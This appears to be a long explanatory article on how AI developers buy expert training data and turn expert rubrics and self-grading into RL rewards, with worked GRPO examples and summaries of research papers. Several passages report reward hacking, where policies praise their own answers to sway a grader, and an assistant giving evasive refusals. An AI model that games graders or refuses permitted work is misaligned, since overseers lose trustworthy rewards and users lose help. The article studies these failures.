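Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. People across the industry attribute these interruptions to the way developers train models. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a supplier, which recruits chemists. When the first batch is ready, work stops while the developer trains on it and checks the effect. The developer may then want a slightly different kind of task, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new tasks take longer than the supplier budgeted for, it cuts pay or presses people to work faster.

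In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It had told them to expect the work to last longer. It then invited them to do the same work in a renamed project for $16 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In reply to the feature, Mercor said that contract work of this kind "can extend, pause, or end at any time", and attributed many of the complaints to workers who had expected something like a full-time job. People at Surge's DataAnnotation often learn they have lost their work by logging in and finding no tasks.

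Mercor contractors' computers run software called Insightful, which records their activity to the second. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. One contractor, afraid of missing the target times, switched the software off while reading instructions and worked those minutes unpaid. Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI to do the tasks.

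This degree of control is central to several lawsuits. Workers have sued Mercor, Surge and Scale for treating them as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, breaks or unemployment benefits. Scale was settling its case when the feature appeared. Mercor was also sued in April 2026 over its handling of personal data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* reports the plaintiffs' claims that Mercor shared data from contractors' computers with clients and trained AI models on recorded interviews. Mercor said it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

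Contractors usually know the developer only as "the client" and the project only by a codename. If they discover who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell even their colleagues. Surge's name appears nowhere on DataAnnotation's website, and Surge has said that its own clients demand confidentiality. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, argues that this secrecy keeps pay down because workers who cannot prove their experience cannot ask to be paid for it. Secrecy may also affect the data. Katya did not know what her project was for, and an expert in that position has to guess which mistakes would matter most to the model's users.

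### How the supply chain affects the data

Time pressure can lead experts to use chatbots for part of their work, so developers don't get all the expert judgement they pay for. One retail specialist was writing tasks to defeat a model when her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to make her request harder for them, and had another rewrite it to sound more human. A reviewer may not notice that such a task draws partly on chatbots' suggestions rather than the expert's own knowledge of where models fail. If the same happens with rubrics, the expert's criteria stop being an independent check on the model.

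Experts may also supply material they have no right to share. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged at a 2025 conference that the volume of work people submit could compromise trade secrets. For a banker who moonlights for Mercor, the easiest way to write a realistic task would be to adapt one from the office.

Another problem arises when the same company supplies both training data and tests. Mercor publishes APEX. Surge maintained eight public benchmarks in August 2026 and combined them into one score, the Tuesday Work Index. Scale offers model evaluation alongside its data. When APEX appeared, the best of 21 models scored 64.2%, and a developer that wanted to do better could buy training data from the company that wrote the test, so low scores are good for Mercor's business. High scores may also mislead, because a model can improve by learning the experts' preferences if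 the same pool of experts writes both the training tasks and the test. Mercor keeps some APEX tasks private, which stops developers from training on the exact questions but not on similar ones by the same people. This doesn't prove that a benchmark is biased, and few other organisations could recruit such panels of experts, but it is a good reason to prefer tests from organisations that don't sell training data.

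Suppliers also learn a lot about their clients, since an order for chemistry tasks reveals that a model is weak in chemistry. This became a problem in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, without voting rights, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new AI laboratory. According to Contrary Research, Meta's competitors OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale. They could leave quickly because most large developers buy from several suppliers. Mercor and Surge took over much of Scale's lost business. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents about Scale's customers before joining Mercor.

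Developers that had moved to Mercor found that it carried risks too. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library that connects applications to AI models. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In June, Mercor sent its experts a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which dated the intrusion to 24–30 March and confirmed that the intruder had downloaded personal information. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

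Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some clients' datasets and details of secret projects. Mercor's notice covers only the experts' personal data, so it neither supports nor contradicts those reports. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. A rival with stolen rubrics would learn what a developer was trying to teach its model. If the rubrics belonged to a benchmark, anyone who had them could train on them and inflate their score.

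The damage to Mercor's business seems to have been brief. By July 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in November that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. If it does, competing laboratories in the United States and China could be using the same experts.

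### Which occupations have a public test?

Data companies can supply a police sergeant or a geophysicist, but public benchmarks cover few such jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks, including Mercor's own APEX tests, cover 208 of 923 occupations. The occupations come from a US Department of Labor list, which breaks them down into 18,797 tasks. A language model matches each benchmark question to the tasks it resembles. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

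By this rule, benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total. They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Six of the 22 job families have no coverage. Mercor finds that benchmark makers have favoured occupations with large total wages, so lawyers' tasks are well covered while those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly appear.

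The rule is generous in that a single task is enough to count an occupation, when occupations have about 20 on average. It is stricter in other ways. Mercor left out benchmarks made up only of questions or requests for advice, and those that leading models have already mastered, and it limited the number from any one job family. It warns that its list is incomplete, which lowers the count by an unknown amount. Human experts checked the language model's matching only on the APEX tests. Mercor also says it hopes to help fill the gaps, and it sells that kind of work. A longer list would surely raise the figure of 208, but it would have to be much longer to change the result for teachers or nurses, whose employers have little public evidence for checking a developer's claims.

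## How does an expert's checklist become a reward?

RL needs a single number for every answer, and turning a rubric into that number takes five steps:

1. An expert, or a model in the expert's place, writes criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight. Desired features get positive weights and faults get negative ones.
2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt, often 8 or 16.
3. A model grader reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or unmet.
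4. A formula combines the marks and weights into one reward per answer.
5. An update makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for thousands of prompts.

### From marks to one number

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula for step 4. An answer earns points for each desired criterion it meets and for each fault it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of the absolute weights:

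R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader finds the statement true of the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers the positive weights and the second the negative ones. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so a prompt with thirty criteria counts no more than a prompt with five.

Suppose the rubric for the dinner question has four criteria: the reply names a suitable restaurant (+5), confirms that it opens on Tuesday (+3), gives the address (+2), and describes a dish that is not on the menu (−4). The absolute values of the weights add up to 14. The policy writes four answers.

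| Answer | Restaurant (+5) | Tuesday (+3) | Address (+2) | Invented dish (−4) | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met | Unmet | Met | Avoided | 11 | 0.79 |
| 2 | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Avoided | 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Met | Met | Met | Committed | 10 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Avoided | 4 | 0.29 |

Answer 4 is only a question about what kind of food the friend likes. It still earns 4 points because it describes no dishes, and so contains no invented ones.

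### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Researchers who train on rubrics commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an update rule that DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics. An older rule, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, the critic, to estimate the policy's expected reward on a prompt. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's average reward as the estimate.

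Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 8.5 points and the standard deviation is about 2.7, so the advantages, in the order of the table, are +0.93, +0.19, +0.56 and −1.67. The further an advantage is from zero, the more strongly the update changes that answer's probability.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. It compares an answer's new probability with its probability when the policy generated it, and ignores gains once the ratio of the two leaves a set range. If the range is 20% either way, answer 1 stops changing the policy once it has become 20% more likely.

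An answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in the group, which is why, as Lambert notes, GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt than PPO. Answer 2 is slightly above average here. If answer 4 had earned 12 points, the mean would have been 10.5, and the update would have made answer 2 less likely.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a common way to handle groups in which every answer gets the same score, which is to keep collecting answers and update the model only when enough of them have a nonzero advantage. Rubrics give partial credit, so these ties happen less often. If an answer had to include all three desired features and no invented dish to pass, all four answers in the example would fail and the update would be zero.

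### How a fault gets reinforced

Answer 3 meets every desired criterion but includes an invented dish. It still scores above the mean, so the update makes it more likely. Because the update applies to the whole answer, the policy becomes slightly more likely to produce both the invented dish and the correct address.

A heavier penalty would prevent this, but with these four answers it would have to exceed 6 points to bring answer 3 below the mean. At −10, the weight that PRBench reserves for errors that ruin an answer, answer 3 would tie with answer 4, which recommends nothing. An expert who chooses −4 may well consider that a serious penalty, since only the restaurant itself counts for more. But whether it discourages the fault depends on how the other answers score, and the expert doesn't see those answers.

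Later training may correct the error. Once most answers meet all three desired criteria, they differ only in whether they invent a dish. In a group with three perfect answers and one like answer 3, the flawed answer has an advantage of −1.73, slightly worse than answer 4's in the original group. But if every answer invents a dish by then, they all score 10 and the update is zero, so training can't correct the error.

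Other versions of the formula don't remove the problem. Some researchers subtract the penalties from the points earned and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives the four answers scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0. The gaps between the scores stay in the same proportions, so GRPO computes the same advantages. Developers can also change the scoring rule, for example by letting one serious fault cancel all the credit.

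### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a July 2025 paper by researchers at Scale AI, tested whether this kind of reward improves a model. The team assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts from existing datasets, averaging 7.5 criteria each. The team then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

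GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, each time working from a reference answer that an expert or a stronger model had written. Expert knowledge therefore reached the policy only indirectly, and for some prompts perhaps not at all.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 as a safer start. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why a partial correction is safer. These criteria closely follow the reference answer, so they are correct if that answer is.

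In a chemistry example, the model had much less information to work from. The whole reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, yet the rubric has seven criteria. One of them gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The model took this word from the question, where it is probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers" that a chemist would have queried.

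The researchers compared two ways of using a rubric. In separate scoring, the grader marks each criterion on its own, and the reward is a weighted sum of those marks. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In overall scoring, the grader reads the entire rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. The researchers also trained policies without tailored rubrics, using a plain 1–10 mark, a 1–10 mark based on comparison with the reference answer, or the same few generic criteria for every prompt.

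Overall scoring worked best. It beat the plain mark by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The gain over marking against a reference answer was smaller but consistent. Generic criteria did worse than tailored ones because they missed each prompt's specific requirements.

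GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so part of the 31% gain there may come from the model learning to suit that grader. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is easier to trust because that test has fixed answers.

The most successful variant dropped the weighted sum, which weakens the case for the step-by-step method a little. The researchers say fixed weights are harder to tune and sometimes brittle, though easier to interpret. When each criterion is scored separately, a developer can see which one an answer failed. A single overall score, such as 6 out of 10, doesn't show this, and the grader has to decide how much an invented dish should lower the score.

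Penalties for faults had no measurable effect in a follow-up experiment, where policies scored 37.2% on a HealthBench subset with or without the pitfall criteria. The researchers suggest that a model has trouble writing useful pitfall criteria because it must anticipate how another model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. The penalties may also have been too small to matter, since the chemistry rubric's pitfall had a weight of −1, against 5 for each essential point.

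### Do experts write better rubrics than models?

HealthBench includes rubrics written by physicians, so the same team could compare them directly with rubrics written by a model. The team trained policies on about 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested them on another 1,000.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain 1–10 mark | 23.9% |
| 1–10 mark against a reference answer | 31.7% |
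| o3-mini's rubrics, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| o3-mini's rubrics, written with the reference answer | 35.9% |

When o3-mini could see the reference answer, its rubrics did 1.1 points better than the physicians'. That difference is probably noise, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. Without the reference answer, o3-mini's rubrics did almost four points worse. On this evidence, having a good answer to work from mattered more than having a physician write the rubric.

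The choice of model mattered too. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, close to the physicians' result. This gives developers a reason to have experts write reference answers and a model write the criteria, although writing reference answers also takes experts a long time.

A second comparison favours human-written rubrics, but less clearly than it seems. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a slightly different version of the same Qwen model on two sets of prompts, one of general requests and one covering physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Specialists wrote the science rubrics, which averaged 18 criteria each. The team also had o3-mini write rubrics for the same prompts. The human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures.

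On the science set, the policy trained on specialists' rubrics scored 39.2% on held-out prompts, and the policy trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 37.1%. But specialists also wrote the held-out rubrics, under the same guidelines, which favours the policy trained on their criteria. The two policies scored almost the same on the two outside tests. The policy trained on specialists' rubrics scored 36.2% on GPQA-Diamond, against 36.6% for the other, and 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 79.2%. The questions in these tests have single correct answers, though, so the scores might not measure an improvement in how well a model explains or qualifies its conclusions.

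For general requests, human-written rubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers, to 46.4%, compared with 39.5% for rubrics written by o3-mini. When corrected for length, the figures were 28.0% and 28.2%, so longer answers probably account for the advantage. Both studies come from Scale AI, which sells human-written rubrics, and both trained a model with only seven billion parameters. It remains unclear how the comparison would turn out for a leading model, whose mistakes are harder for another model to foresee.

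Developers also combine the two sources. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Meta built with Surge AI to test how well models follow complicated instructions. Experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics. The same person wrote each prompt and its criteria, so that the criteria would match what the writer meant to ask. The benchmark includes only prompts on which a model had failed. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.9%.

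Meta considered it impractical to have people write rubrics for the much larger number of prompts that training requires. Instead, it trained one model to write rubrics, using a small set of expert-written examples, and a grader to apply them, using human verdicts. It also added criteria meant to discourage reward hacking. Training with this system improved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 percentage points on the benchmark, but this gain does not measure how much the experts' examples contributed.

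Models that write rubrics without such help have a known weakness. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that their criteria tend to cover general qualities such as clarity and relevance and neglect the facts on which a particular task depends. Researchers have tried to give the rubric writer something more specific to work from:

- In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model learns to write criteria that distinguish better answers from worse ones, with separate criteria for the prompt's explicit rules and for broader principles.
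- In *ARES* (2026), a model reads a document from the pre-training collection and writes a question, an answer and a rubric in one pass. This gives the rubric a source outside the model's memory and produces about ten times as much data as earlier work.
- In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model learns criteria that separate experts' published writing from the policy's current attempts. The policy trains on them, and the process repeats until the criteria can no longer tell the two apart.

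The *Aligning Autoresearch* method produced large gains on academic papers, fiction and Wikipedia sections. Experts did not have to label anything because the method used work they had already produced. But the researchers acknowledge that the learned rubrics may be biased towards their own model and do not yet fully capture expert quality.

Policies do improve when trained on rubrics that models write. *RubricArmor* (2026) generated rubrics for 2,000 user requests with several competing methods and trained three small policies on them. Every method improved all three policies on two general tests. The experiment did not include expert-written rubrics, and most everyday requests do not need them, so it provides little evidence about law or medicine.

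### Adding criteria during training

People write rubrics before training, so they have to guess how the policy will behave. RL changes that behaviour, and after a thousand steps the policy's answers may contain habits that no one had seen when the criteria were written. Rezaei and colleagues mention policies that learned to praise their own answers, which a rubric writer would be unlikely to forbid in advance. Phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant" often led the grader to mark the advice as relevant.

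Fixed criteria can also miss good behaviour. One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which helps the reader. Another adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the first.

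Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of the policy writes eight more.
2. A model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the existing rubric does not cover.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights, and a further pass removes duplicates. About eight new criteria remain.
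4. The grader marks the answers against the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Under the instructions, every new criterion must come from something in one of the two answers, not from o3-mini's general knowledge. The criteria should also separate helpful answers from those that game the system. The resulting criteria included ones against listing too many items and against procedures that require modern technology to reproduce.

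Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a short proof. They assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, including any that nobody wrote down. The error in the update is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a criterion that matters lowers this limit. The proof assumes that the new criteria and their weights are correct, but o3-mini may get either wrong.

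The experiments suggest it usually did well enough. On the held-out science prompts, whose rubrics contained no added criteria, the score rose from 39.2% with the specialists' rubrics alone to 41.5%. GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, and the length-corrected rate rose from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers explain only part of that gain.

Comparing two answers appears to be important. When o3-mini wrote new criteria from a single answer, the AlpacaEval win rate reached only 48.1%, and the GPQA-Diamond score fell to 33.6%, below the untrained model's 34.7%. Adding one fixed list of general requirements to every rubric also did worse than OnlineRubrics. But no expert reviewed the new criteria during training, so specialists determined less of the reward as o3-mini added criteria.

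### What the grading costs

Grading by rubric is cheap when the model being trained is small. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present open-source software for rubric grading and use it to train a Qwen model with four billion parameters. They took 402 of the expert-written AdvancedIF prompts, kept a fifth for validation, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade eight answers to each prompt. The grading for all 50 training steps cost about $12.

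Those steps involved roughly 12,800 answers with more than seven criteria each, so judging an answer on one criterion cost around a hundredth of a cent. The $12 would pay an expert for less than nine minutes at Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour. Training a leading model would require far more answers, and longer ones, but the expensive part of a rubric is clearly writing it.

The average training score rose modestly, from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth, so the last version of a model isn't necessarily the one to keep. The decline was not reward hacking, because the policy got worse by the grader's own measure.

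Rao and Callison-Burch evaluated the policy on the validation prompts every five steps and selected step 25, where the score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795. This somewhat overstates the gain, because they used the same prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to measure its improvement. When they generated fresh answers and had a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 81 prompts. Most of the improvement was in style, phrasing and format, and some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

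## How can a model grade its own answers?

In the rubric experiments above, a separate model did the grading. The main argument for letting the policy grade itself instead is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as in Sudoku.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding a function whose rate of change matches a given formula can take ingenuity, but anyone can test a suggested function by comparing its rate of change with the formula numerically at a few points. A mathematician may spend years on a proof that Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, verifies in seconds. In both cases, though, a program does the checking, and a model's own checks may be no more reliable than its attempts.

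Training a model on its own marks can also make it more consistent. A model that solves a problem in four attempts out of ten has the necessary knowledge but uses it unreliably. If it tends to give the four good attempts higher marks, training on those marks makes good attempts more common.

The main obstacle is still that a model makes the same errors when grading as when answering. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, and the developer treats its most common answer as correct. If the wrong attempts are spread over many answers, the correct one will be the most common. But if half of all attempts make the same mistake, the developer will probably treat that wrong answer as correct, and sampling a thousand answers instead of ten makes this more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement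 Learning*, split the error of such votes into chance variation between samples and a bias in the model's usual answer. They conclude that the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

How much outside supervision remains varies a great deal from one method to another.

### Written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. The first stage of the method works by imitation:

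1. The model answers a prompt that invites harmful behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Its first answer recommends an app.
2. An instruction based on one of 16 written principles, picked at random, asks the model to say what is wrong with its answer. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, and now advises against hacking.
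4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions. A pre-trained model then learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model compares the answers for harm. The assistant from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model without fine-tuning, reads both answers and a principle, then chooses the answer that better fits the principle. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities of the two choices become the label, and the labels train a reward model for RL. Strictly speaking, only the critiques in the first stage are self-assessment, because the feedback model is not the model being trained.

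The feedback model replaced human labels only for harm, where it made 182,831 comparisons. People still made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, and they wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and only slightly less helpful. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because Anthropic had changed what it asked workers to prefer. When it collected the earlier labels, it asked only which answer was more harmless, and this taught the older assistant to give evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, it told workers to prefer answers that explained the assistant's objections, so they marked the older assistant down for evasiveness that its training labels had rewarded. This supports one of Anthropic's reasons for using principles,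 which is that a developer who changes its mind about evasiveness can rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting new human labels.

Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Critiques helped small models, but large models produced almost equally harmless revisions when told to rewrite an answer without criticising it first. Using more principles had no clear effect on the harmlessness of the revisions, although the researchers say it made them more varied, which widens the range of answers available to RL.

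Too much RL made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add the same reassurance, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies. The policy learned to use such phrases, evidently because the feedback model scored them highly. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it gave its chosen answer a probability near 100% every time. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the policy's answers less extreme.

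Anthropic still uses a constitution in training Claude. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, replaces the list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. These explanations leave more to the model's interpretation than rules do, but the document keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

### Repeated rounds of writing and scoring

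In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays the same while the policy improves. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, saw this as a bottleneck. They instead had one model write and score answers, so that training could improve both skills.

The team, from Meta and New York University, started with the pre-trained model Llama 2 70B and two small sets of human data. The first contained 3,200 requests with good answers written by people. The second taught the model to grade. The team had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept 1,630 of its evaluations in which the scores agreed with the human rankings. After imitating both sets, the model went through the following loop twice:

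1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, adding a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
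5. An update makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

The first pass produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The results improved each time:

| | After imitating human data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
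| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the first column | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, and the answers more than doubled in length, so part of the gain may reflect a preference for longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same trend. That makes a real improvement likely, but the test was small.

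The grading depended heavily on people. Before the model had seen any examples of grading, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Examples selected with human rankings raised this by 13.6 percentage points, while the two passes of self-scoring added only 3.0. The wording of the instructions mattered even more. With a different five-point scale, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, the untrained grader agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time.

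The method did little for mathematics, and accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two passes. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helped the model make better use of the knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to correct the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution, because it is hard to tell from a single mark where a long calculation went wrong.

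The grader may also stop improving before the writer does. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that this limits the quality of feedback and leads to reward hacking. It describes a successor method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the better ones. This gives the grader more practice, but the same model is still checking its own work and can repeat its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues ran their loop in only one setting and expected the gains to level off eventually.

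### Rubrics, with a grader that learns from checkable tasks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-assessment on a much larger scale for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model introduced in July 2025. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model trained on verifiable rewards where a program could check the answer, and on its own judgements for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions.

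Before RL began, Moonshot trained K2 to judge answers using public and in-house preference datasets. During RL, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. The resulting ranking determines the reward. Meanwhile, K2 works on problems with verifiable rewards, and Moonshot uses these answers to keep updating the critic. For instance, if a program finds one solution correct and another wrong, the critic can learn to rank the correct one higher.

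The critic works with three groups of rubrics:

- Core rubrics apply broadly. They ask for clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or remarks about the question itself.
- Prescriptive rubrics forbid two specific tricks. An answer must not open with praise such as "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is a good answer.
- Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

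The ban on self-justification addresses the self-praise that Rezaei and colleagues observed. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, the critic may weigh the rubric against its own preferences, so the written criteria do not fully determine the reward.

Updating the critic on checkable problems gives self-assessment a regular source of outside evidence. If the critic starts to favour wrong solutions in mathematics, the program's verdicts can correct it. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. It may do so for skills that both kinds of task require, such as following an argument closely. But a program that checks equations gives the critic no information about whether a short story is dull. K2 did well on open-ended tests, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind votes. Those results reflect all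 of K2's training, so they do not measure what the self-critique contributed.

Moonshot's researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident. The rules penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation when the user asks for one. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty on questions without a clear answer. InstructGPT, whose labellers rewarded humility, hedged too much. Even a critic that applied the rubrics perfectly would make K2 overconfident, because this error is in the criteria that people wrote.

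### Agreement among a model's own answers

Some methods use no principles, preferences or rubrics. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions, and the next vote uses the updated model's solutions.

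This method raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its MATH-500 score was close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Many other models gained less, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

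After training, a model can score higher than its original majority vote, even though that vote supplied the first labels. On AMC, another competition test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score after training was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. A new majority vote sets the labels at every training step, so better answers lead to better labels, and what the model learns from one problem can help with others.

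TTRL's success on the AIME is harder to explain, because only 37% of the first labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and out of ten attempts two give 7, one gives 12 and seven give other numbers, all different. 7 wins the vote and becomes the label. The two 7s wrongly get a reward and the 12 wrongly gets none, but the other seven attempts rightly get none, so seven of the ten rewards are correct even though the label is wrong.

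This explanation is incomplete. The average reward in the example is 0.2, so GRPO gives each 7 an advantage of +2 and every other answer, including the 12, an advantage of −0.5. The update therefore makes the model more likely to answer 7. Training can push the model toward a wrong answer on a particular problem even when most rewards are correct, so the overall gains probably came from problems where the vote was right and from skills that carried over.

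Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL depends on the model's prior knowledge. They sorted MATH-500 by difficulty and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest problems and by 16.8 on the hardest. The model's own votes helped least on hard problems, where expert labels are most valuable.

### Confidence as a reward

A vote requires final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and legal opinions. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Intuitor that doesn't need a final answer. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how confidently the model predicts each piece of its own text.

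At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, and averages the result over the whole answer:

self-certainty = average of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's prediction, U gives every option the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With only four possible words, predicting 25% for each scores 0, and predicting 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores about 2.1. GRPO then favours the answers with the highest average scores.

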